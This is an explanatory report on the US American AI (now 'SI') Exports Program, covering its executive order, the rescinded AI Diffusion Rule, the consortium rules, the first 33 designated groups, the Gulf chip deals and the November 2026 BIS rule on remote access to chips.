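# The American AI Exports Program

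## What the executive order created and what it replaced

The American AI Exports Program is a US Commerce Department program for selling American artificial intelligence abroad. President Donald Trump created it with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. Companies form groups called consortia that each offer a complete system, from chips and data centers to finished applications. Commerce decides which offers serve the national interest and puts those on a menu that American officials take to foreign governments and firms. The International Trade Administration, which runs the Program within Commerce, reported that companies had filed 78 applications when the first window closed in mid-2026 (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026)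 reports that a place on the menu brings priority in government-to-government contacts, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Commerce set a second phase to open on 30 November, in which companies can seek help with a single deal without offering a complete system.

The Program's official name is now the American SI Exports Program. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), announced the order the same day. The order changes only the wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are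 exempt. AI developers use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "SI" and "AI" on the same government web pages. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a late-2026 regulation is therefore an ordinary AI chip, and Commerce's *National SI Center* (2026), which calls itself the national gateway for these exports, is the office that opened earlier in the year as the National AI Center.

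### Chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, American policy on AI hardware abroad consisted mainly of restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licenses, has been widening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls aim to limit how much computing power companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, which require large clusters of these chips to train and run. BIS justifies the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by warning that advanced models could help a hostile state build more effective weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation.

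Controls on chip sales to China work only if China can't get access to chips sold elsewhere. A buyer in a third country can ship the chips on to China, which officials call diversion, or rent out their use over a network. To address this, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, though BIS exempted some destinations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and eighteen others, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, would have faced effectively no restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have kept their existing tight limits. All other countries, including India and the Gulf states,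 could have bought chips up to a cap.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, a measure of computing power, rather than in number of chips, because chips vary widely in performance. An exception for small orders allowed each buyer in the capped group to receive up to 26.9 million units a year, roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Larger orders needed a license, and BIS would have counted licensed shipments against a fixed allocation for the buyer's country.

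Data center operators could avoid the country allocation by having BIS vet them in advance as "validated end users". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the requirements, which were to meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services and pass checks on ownership, staff and supply chain. An operator headquartered in one of the favored countries could then build almost anywhere, if it kept no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favored group and less than 7% in any one country there. Operators from the capped countries could also apply, with a ceiling equivalent to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set that ceiling one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The capped countries could therefore have run AI on a large scale and trained a good deal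 of it, but not the most advanced models.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker. BIS proposed to control the weights of closed models (those whose makers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to refuse export licenses for them by default. The rule exempted users in the favored countries, all models with openly published weights, and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls these the first export controls on model weights.

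Chip and AI executives objected that the rule would stifle development. European Union officials feared for their chip supply, with some reason, since the favored list included only ten of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration took up both complaints. According to Steptoe, it argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months, which, as Morrison Foerster point out, left exporters in doubt about the parts that only restated older BIS guidance. BIS formally rescinded the rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and mostly concerns diversion and remote access to chips.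 It removed the worldwide license requirement, several of the exceptions and the whole category for model weights. It kept an exception for shipments to private companies, outside the arms-embargoed countries, that develop, produce or store such chips. It also kept the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under American law when American technology goes into them.

### From the Action Plan to the order

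Ten weeks after the May announcement, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, its general strategy for the technology. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The Program comes from the third pillar. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls* stresses that the plan pairs wider exports to allies with stricter controls on adversaries. The administration was therefore still restricting exports, though it had given up on rationing chips to the countries in between.

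It wanted to offer those countries a "turnkey" product that would meet demand abroad and displace rival nations' products, according to Davis Polk (2025). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), explained the reasoning at a public event described in *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS. He argued that foreign governments, particularly poorer ones, struggle to navigate the American industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell packages that are easy to understand. IAPS suspects a further motive, which is that American firms may neglect poorer markets because the revenue is small, while Washington cares about those markets for reasons other than profit.

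IAPS also sees a tension in the idea, because the same plan urges allies to build on American technology, while a package that includes everything from chips to applications leaves a buyer little to build.

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan came out. The order does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule and had no legal effect on it. It replaced the rule only as a policy, in that the government's main instrument toward the middle group of countries changed from a quota to a sales effort. IAPS suggested that the Program might eventually become a friendlier version of the validated end user scheme, in which companies would get easier access to chips in return for security commitments.

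### The order, section by section

The executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), takes up less than three pages in the Federal Register. Sections 1 and 2 state its purpose, which is to have American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide and to make other countries less dependent on AI from U.S. adversaries.

Section 3 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to establish the Program, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the director of OSTP. The deadline, 21 October 2025, fell during a government shutdown that Axios, in *How Trump's planned AI exports program works*, thought might cause delays. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* reports that Commerce announced the launch that same day. In mid-November Commerce was still extending the period for industry comments, according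 to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, and it did not invite proposals until April 2026. The order allowed this because it set a deadline for establishing the Program but none for issuing the call for proposals. Companies had 90 days to respond once a call was issued.

Each proposal must contain a "full-stack" package, which the order divides into five layers. Axios gave the company examples used here before the launch.

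1. Hardware and infrastructure, meaning AI chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services and networking (Nvidia or AMD for chips, Dell for servers, Amazon or Microsoft for cloud services). Applicants must describe how much of it comes from American factories.
2. Data pipelines and labeling systems, the tools that move data and annotate it for training (Scale AI, Meta).
3. AI models and systems (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude).
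4. Measures to secure those models and systems, including against cyberattack.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education, farming or software engineering.

The fifth layer, applications, is unusual because companies rarely build a data center with a fixed list of applications in mind. IAPS asked whether a consortium could let customers use spare capacity for other applications. Commerce later softened the requirement. In its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), it promised to read the layers "expansively" and accepted that an individual sale might use only some of them.

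A proposal must also name target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help the group wants, and comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies. The order contains little on security. The Action Plan referred to deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", but the order omits this phrase and leaves applicants to propose their own measures under the fourth layer. It also has no separate test for the safety of the models, such as how a model behaves once a foreign ministry is using it.

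Commerce selects proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of OSTP. The selected proposals become "priority AI export packages" and get priority access to the financing tools in section 4.

That section puts the State Department in charge of organizing support for the packages after another department has chosen them. The Secretary of State must write a single government strategy for exporting American AI and line up technical, financial and diplomatic resources for the chosen packages. The department also coordinates American participation in international AI initiatives, encourages partner countries to adopt "pro-innovation" regulation, and looks for foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage. It must also work with the Small Business Administration to steer investment toward small American firms.

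Under Section 5, the order depends on Congress providing funds and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This is standard legal text, but it matters to a company deciding whether to apply.

### Who would supply the money

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) told companies to expect support such as loans and guarantees through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of federal agencies under the Secretary of State. The group's legal basis is a 2019 statute and a memorandum that President Biden signed in June 2024. Trump's order added the Small Business Administration and OSTP to its members. The group coordinates agencies that can lend, but it has no lending power of its own. The order identifies those agencies' tools by citing the statutes that authorize them.

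The largest is the Export-Import Bank, which makes direct loans to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from private banks. By IAPS's figures, the law let it have $135 billion outstanding at one time in mid-2025, and it had used $34.1 billion, leaving about $100 billion available. Unlike the bank, the International Development Finance Corporation can buy equity in projects and insure investors against political risk, such as a government seizing their property. Its ceiling at that time was $60 billion, with only $11 billion still available. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance before anyone has committed to build. It does not lend, so its practical limit is the budget Congress gives it each year.

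The order did not increase any of these sums. It directed the agencies to use "available" tools as far as the law permits, so an AI data center has to compete with every other American export for the bank's capacity. IAPS concluded that even if the bank and the finance corporation devoted all their spare capacity to AI, the total financing open to American companies would not grow by much. It thought a partial loan could still change an exporter's decisions, and that the unspecified "incentives" a consortium may request could be worth more than the loans.

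Under Commerce's call for proposals, designation, the formal decision to put a package on the menu, guarantees neither financing nor an export license. The call offers referrals, and each agency keeps its own legal authority and its own standards for judging a loan. Early descriptions of the Program had made the money sound more certain. Axios reported in October 2025, six months before the call, that accepted companies "would get federal loans, government investment and expedited licensing".

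Licensing and diplomacy are therefore the likelier benefits, and their value depends on the destination. With the AI Diffusion Rule not in force, a company could ship chips to many countries without a license, and IAPS found it hard to say what the Program would change in those cases. Where a sale does need a license, priority in the review is useful. Sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed licenses when the two countries made their chip deals with Washington in May 2025, and IAPS read the order as an attempt to turn those deals into a general method. BIS's November 2026 rule has since extended the license requirement to five more countries, with an exemption for American-headquartered recipients.

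## The first selection round: rules, applicants and the 33 groups chosen

Commerce named the first packages almost thirteen months after launching the Program. It began in October 2025 with a request for information, a formal invitation to comment before an agency writes its rules. Commerce kept comments open into December because companies wanted more time.

The think tanks that replied mostly liked the idea. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) called it a strong opportunity to cement the American lead over China, and CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) described the proposal as "ambitious and essential". The chip industry association SEMI also responded, on 13 December. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory chip makers, focused more narrowly on whether foreign companies could take part. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Opens 'AI Export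 Program' to Foreign Firms*, their input was reflected in the eventual rules, which allow foreign companies to join a consortium but not lead one.

Commerce announced the first call for proposals on 16 March 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June. The call covered only "pre-set" consortia, which are standing groups that offer a complete package to many buyers and do not need to have a customer already. In July the International Trade Administration promised to review all 78 applications in full and said the Secretary of Commerce would make the final decisions.

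The decisions came later than the call had indicated. Commerce intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days (14 days in another passage of the same notice) and decide within 60 calendar days after that. A complete proposal filed on the last day should therefore have received a decision by about 19 September, but Commerce named the first consortia eight weeks later, on 16 November. The delay was longer for early applicants, because Commerce had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis. A complete proposal filed on 1 April should have received a decision around 20 June, before the window closed. These time frames were not legally binding, and Commerce could delay the 60-day count by asking an applicant for clarification.

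### Who may lead, join and supply

The International Trade Administration set out the rules in its call for proposals. Each consortium has one anchor member, which files the proposal and deals with Commerce on the group's behalf. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it can't be a subsidiary of a foreign company. The American arm of a German software company could therefore supply applications to a consortium but not lead it. The anchor must also affirm that it has sold products or services abroad and can manage delivery in several countries.

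Beyond that, Commerce left the form of a consortium open. The group needs no particular legal structure and has no minimum or maximum size, and one member can supply several layers. The main constraint is that the largest supplier in each layer, by value, must be a member, so an anchor can't file a proposal built around another company's chips or models unless that company joins.

Companies from a "country of concern" may not take part. The 2026 US defense authorization act defines this category, which includes China. The ban covers any company that has its legal home or main place of business in such a country, or in which that country's government, firms or nationals hold a majority stake. It applies to members, subcontractors and the local partners who install and maintain a system in the buyer's country.

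Hardware is a partial exception. Applicants must disclose any layer 1 product that comes from a country-of-concern company, "whether a consortium member or not". Requiring disclosure would be pointless if Commerce refused all such products, so the notice seems to allow some Chinese-made equipment in a data center if the maker only supplies goods and isn't a subcontractor. The notice doesn't explain how to distinguish a supplier from a subcontractor.

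The rules are tighter for AI models, and the owner of the intellectual property must pass two tests. First, the owner must not be owned or controlled by a country of concern or its nationals. This test omits the word "majority", which appears in the rules for the other layers, so a minority Chinese stake might disqualify a model if it carried control. Second, American persons or companies must own and control at least 51% of the owner.

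A variant of the second test applies to open-weight models, whose weights are public. The model's owner need not be American if an American-controlled company handles the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. An American cloud company could therefore include a French developer's open-weight model in its package, but not the developer's closed model, unless Commerce made a case-by-case exception for a foreign supplier selling in its home country. Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, fail the test no matter who deploys them. The notice has no rule for a model that an American company has built by further training a Chinese one. This practice is common enough that Commerce will probably have to decide whether such models qualify.

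### The 51% hardware test

Commerce presumes that a package meets the domestic content part of its review if at least 51% of the value of the package's hardware is American content. American content means value that originates in US-based manufacturing, including American inputs, assembly and services associated with the manufacturing. A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan might therefore count for much less than its price, depending on how much of the design work qualifies as a service tied to manufacturing.

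The following package, with invented numbers, has hardware worth $1 billion.

| Item | Value | American share | American content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $600 million | 30% | $180 million |
| Servers and storage | $200 million | 80% | $160 million |
| Networking | $120 million | 75% | $90 million |
| Cooling and power | $80 million | 75% | $60 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | 49% | $490 million |

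Three of the four items are overwhelmingly American, but the package still misses the threshold by $20 million. The consortium could close the gap by moving enough server assembly to the United States to raise the American share of the servers from 80% to 90%. Or it could find chips with an American share just over three percentage points higher, a smaller increase that would be enough because chips make up so much of the total. Where the chips are made will determine whether most packages built around a large data center meet the threshold.

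The notice explicitly states that a package below the 51% threshold is not automatically disqualified, and Commerce may ask the group to adjust its proposal. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee selection either. The test strongly signals to applicants what Commerce wants, and it gives a group that can't meet it a reason to argue its case on other grounds.

### How Commerce decides and what a winner gets

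Commerce makes a "national interest determination" for each eligible proposal, and the notice lists four considerations:

1. whether the proposal complies with the Program's requirements;
2. how far it could advance the goals of the executive order;
3. its national security posture, including export controls, the likely users and uses, and cybersecurity;
4. the design of its cybersecurity layer and how well that matches American standards, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or comparable ones suited to the target market.

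Two of the four considerations concern security and, as in the order, none concerns how the models themselves behave. Commerce doesn't score or rank proposals, and the weight of each consideration can change with the package and the market. Commerce set no cap on the number of designations and committed to designating *any* proposal it finds to be in the national interest, so applicants were not competing for places.

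This makes designation more like a certificate than a prize. A designated package receives "one or more" of the benefits below when American officials judge that to be in the country's interest.

| What Commerce offers | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign officials and advocacy on particular deals | That the government will advocate in any given case, or that the buyer will choose the package |
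| A place on the menu and at Program events | Exclusive support: Commerce can back another consortium, or a company outside the Program |
| Priority review of export license applications linked to a deal | A license |
| Priority referral to federal financing agencies | A loan, insurance, technical assistance or any other federal support |

The second row matters more now that 33 groups have been chosen. An American commercial officer who meets a foreign ministry may find that several designated packages would suit it, and the rules don't specify which to recommend.

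### The 33 consortia

The list that Commerce published on 16 November has 33 consortia but only 19 anchor companies, because several companies lead more than one group. This may be because the rules let a proposal target the whole world, a region or a single country, which gives a large company reason to file separate packages for separate markets. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among the anchors. Armada (2026), which calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", announced on 16 November that Commerce had made it a "priority team leader".

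Commerce has not said that it rejected the other 45 of the 78 applications. The 33 are the first group of designations, and under the call an unsuccessful applicant gets a notice and may resubmit with a short explanation of what has changed.

According to Stan, the package from Salesforce, the business software company, runs on American infrastructure using Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture. Informatica handles data governance. Customers build AI agents on the Agentforce platform, using Salesforce's xGen models or models from other companies. Kendall Collins, who heads Salesforce's government cloud business, leads the bid. The package consists almost entirely of existing Salesforce products, arranged to cover the five layers in the executive order. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

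That is very different from a consortium of rivals and suppliers who come together to build a data center abroad, though both seem to fit the rules. A buyer who wants software agents for a tax office has different needs from one who wants a national computing cluster, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had recommended in March that packages vary in content and scale for this reason. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the institute also urged Commerce to count American-operated cloud services as an export, so that a customer could buy the use of a system without buying the hardware. The April call included cloud services in the first layer, which would allow such purchases.

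Press reports had pointed to bigger names. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration would name Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions". The call for proposals uses a similar term, "National Champion Enterprises", for foreign suppliers. The Journal expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to unveil the list within about a week, and Commerce published its 33 consortia the next day.

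The Journal's report and the list match only loosely. Of the five companies in the report, only Microsoft is among the anchors that IANS names. A company can also be on the list without leading a consortium. Nvidia, for example, would have to be a member of any consortium in which it was the largest hardware supplier by value. "More than two dozen" companies is too many for the 19 anchors, but it could refer to the consortia or to a selection of their members. Three days after Commerce's announcement, Stan was still describing the naming of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as something to come, so the "champions" may be a separate honor.

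### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

While applications were still open, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Teddy Tawil raised the main objection to the Program in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026). They accept the strategic logic of promoting American AI abroad but worry that the government will approve, and take credit for, deals that industry would pursue anyway. They want the administration to treat the Program as economic statecraft and use it to change what happens.

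The first round gives this objection some support. An anchor must already have experience selling abroad, so a newcomer can take part only in a group that someone else leads, and the rules favor companies that need the least help with exporting, such as Salesforce with its 30 countries. OpenAI had also announced its own effort, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the order. It offered to help foreign governments build data centers at home and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens.

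Commerce also promoted American exports long before the Program, and still does. Its Advocacy Center lobbies foreign governments on behalf of American bidders. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the center with more than $383 billion in deals since 20 January 2025, over five times the $73.4 billion from the same period of the Biden administration. Commerce announced that total in October 2026, before it had designated any AI packages. So a company could get government advocacy without a designation, and the Program's web page for applicants, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, describes the new support as an addition to existing services.

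The $383 billion is the gross value of deals in which officials helped, and it doesn't separate out the bidders that would have won without help. A count of AI exports under the Program would have the same flaw.

Supporters have a decent reply, spread across several sources. CNAS, like Kratsios, points to bundled Chinese systems, naming Alibaba's and Huawei's, and adds that the United States has put much less energy into spreading AI abroad than into advancing it. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, adds that early relationships compound, because once a government has built its systems on one supplier's technology, switching gets more expensive every year and the assumptions in the original design outlast the contract. On this view the timing of an American offer matters a great deal, since a sale planned for 2029 would be harder to make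 if a Chinese supplier got there in 2027. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* stresses that the Program can combine financing with diplomacy, including pressure against burdensome foreign regulation, which a company can't easily supply for itself.

The argument from switching costs is the best of these, but it applies only to markets where a Chinese supplier is a serious contender and American companies are slow or absent. It doesn't justify helping Microsoft sell to a government that was going to buy from Microsoft anyway. The Examiner article concedes that American export promotion has a mixed record and has too often served the well-connected.

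Commerce's call included something close to the distinction Winter-Levy and Tawil are asking for. Applicants had to identify their foreign competition in each target market. Proposals would "generally" have a stronger case where there was proven demand and where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But this is a preference. Commerce may designate a package for any market, and the four considerations that govern its decision do not mention the preference by name. How much weight Commerce gives it in practice depends on which markets the 33 packages target and which deals officials choose to spend time on.

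The same question will be harder to avoid in the second phase, when "on-demand" consortia form around a single deal. This suits smaller companies that could never assemble all five layers, and it lets officials concentrate on an active competition with a known rival. But it also means that the company has found its opportunity before it asks for help. In the first round, Commerce invited applicants to attach letters of intent from buyers as optional evidence of interest. Such a letter is good evidence of demand, but it may equally show that the sale was well under way before the government got involved.

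## The Gulf chip deals and the dispute over security

The United States negotiated the largest government-backed sales of American AI abroad directly with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, outside the Program. The first agreements date from Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, two months before he signed the executive order, so no company had to answer a call for proposals or assemble a five-layer package. Commerce announced the latest agreement, with Qatar, a week after naming the 33 consortia, and didn't mention the Program in the announcement. The deals are still the best test so far of what happens when the US government backs AI exports.

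### The United Arab Emirates

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank (G42, 2025).

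The chip numbers come from press reports. Malay Mail (2025) reported a preliminary figure of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of these each year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the UAE. According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), the United States had earlier planned to approve only about 100,000 a year in total, and some officials felt the United States got too little in return for the increase.

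The actual licenses came more slowly and covered fewer chips than the reported deals. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* reports that the first approvals came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. G42 had to wait until November 2025, when Commerce authorized it and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42's allowance was about a third of its reported share for a single year.

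In July 2026 BIS switched from approving quantities to approving buyers. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters can ship advanced chips without a license to UAE government agencies, to G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and to eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Any other recipient in the country still needs a license or must ask BIS to add it to the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what that phrase means.

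Much less hardware is running than these figures suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE by November 2025, but it had acquired them under licenses from the Biden administration. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that they were expected in late October.

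War has also changed the plan. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, with air defenses and some facilities underground. The first phase is expected to go ahead with added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

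### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Saudi agreement came in the same week of May 2025, as part of what the research firm SemiAnalysis calls a $600 billion deal. Its main beneficiary is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain has separate arrangements with many American suppliers, and Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI among its partners. Commerce attached the same general conditions to Humain's 35,000 chips as to G42's, namely "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS would monitor.

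Humain, a Saudi state company, had a system built on AMD's MI355X chips serving customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The first of these chips were due in the fourth quarter, with a newer generation to follow in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of the 84 megawatts, or about 60%, are for an unnamed American customer.

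Qatar signed an economic agreement with Trump in May 2025, but its chip deal came on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, which require operators to establish who is really using their machines. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported from the Qatari side that the two governments had signed an agreement and a memorandum of understanding. The 300,000 is a ceiling on future approvals, and how many chips will arrive is not yet known.

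Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, contrasts Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 approved for each of its neighbors. The comparison is a little misleading because the 35,000 were for one company in each country, while Qatar's total includes chips for American operators. The Qatari company, QAI, would get 100,000, which is still almost three times as many. That is a third of Qatar's chips, a larger share than the fifth that G42 was to get under the reported UAE terms.

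### Objections to the deals

The oldest concern is that the chips will end up in China. Fortune (2025) reported this concern while the UAE deal was still under negotiation, and The Star reported that some American officials thought the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough for a region with close ties to Beijing. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, had said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country.

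Sacks's reply is fairly convincing for the chips that American companies run, since Microsoft would risk its whole position with the US government if its chips went missing. It doesn't cover the chips that G42, Humain and QAI will own. Keeping those secure depends entirely on the conditions attached to the deals, and the public knows little about them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors the partnerships, raised the idea of publicizing the requirements. The UAE's new legal status adds to the doubt. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to the multilateral control regimes, through which governments coordinate export restrictions.

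Chinese companies can also use chips by remote access, which American export rules did not fully cover. According to Mondaq, exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its offices in Malaysia or the UAE. But renting out a chip that stays in someone else's data center is not a shipment. The Gulf agreements address this gap by contract. The UAE campus reserves its computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", and the Qatari terms cover remote access directly. But an approved provider may rent capacity to a firm that rents it on to another, and a check on the provider's own customer may not reveal who ends up using the chips.

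Model theft is a separate risk, because a company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi generally has to keep a copy of the weights there, where an insider or a hacker could try to copy them. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, answered in a statement quoted by Fortune in November 2025 that the arrangement set a new "Gold Standard" for securing models, chips and data. G42 says its chips will operate under its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under Commerce guidelines. Morgan Lewis expects such frameworks, which cover physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, to shape what the United States asks of other companies in the region.

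These assurances come from the parties that want the chips, and outsiders can't check them. Legal protection for model weights has also weakened, because BIS dropped its export controls on them when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. An American developer can still protect its most capable model by not running it abroad, but that is now mostly the developer's decision.

Others object that the deals move computing power out of the United States. Humain's figures imply roughly 320 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, a full five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, though this is a rough estimate because chips differ in how much power they draw. The Middle East Institute replies that the United States needs more total computing power to stay ahead of China and should build some of it with partners. The UAE has also promised to invest in American data centers, and G42 says it will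 match in the United States what it builds at home.

This reply works if American data centers are short of electricity or money, because building in Abu Dhabi then adds capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist, and Emirati investment helps at home too. But if chips are scarce, every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that an American site doesn't get, and investment pledges don't change that. The pledges should also be discounted somewhat, because the UAE has promised $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects, while Fortune puts its annual GDP at about $540 billion. The Iranian strikes showed that American ownership doesn't protect a data center from the risks of its location.

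The conditions that the governments have made public address surveillance least. They aim to keep outsiders, especially Chinese companies, away from the chips. A "know your customer" check does not prevent surveillance by the host government when that government is the customer. The July 2026 rule lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a license. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models.

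BIS defends the rule by pointing to the UAE's help against Iran and its record on controlling sensitive trade. Both are good reasons to trust the UAE with military technology, but neither concerns how it might use AI on its own residents. Some protection remains, since the license-free treatment excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors unless BIS lists them separately, and older restrictions on particular end uses still apply. American cloud companies could also refuse surveillance work under their own terms of service, though that matters less once an agency can buy the chips itself.

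### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

On the day Commerce named the 33 consortia, BIS announced new restrictions on chips abroad. The main one closes much of the gap in controls on remote access. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers indirect access, which at least formally addresses resale. BIS will judge applications case by case, so a license is possible.

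The restriction continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later takes on a large Chinese customer, the owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people, because BIS doesn't consider them the same security threat. This exemption may be hard to police because the operator has to know what its customer is running, and the chips used for recommender systems can often train other AI models too.

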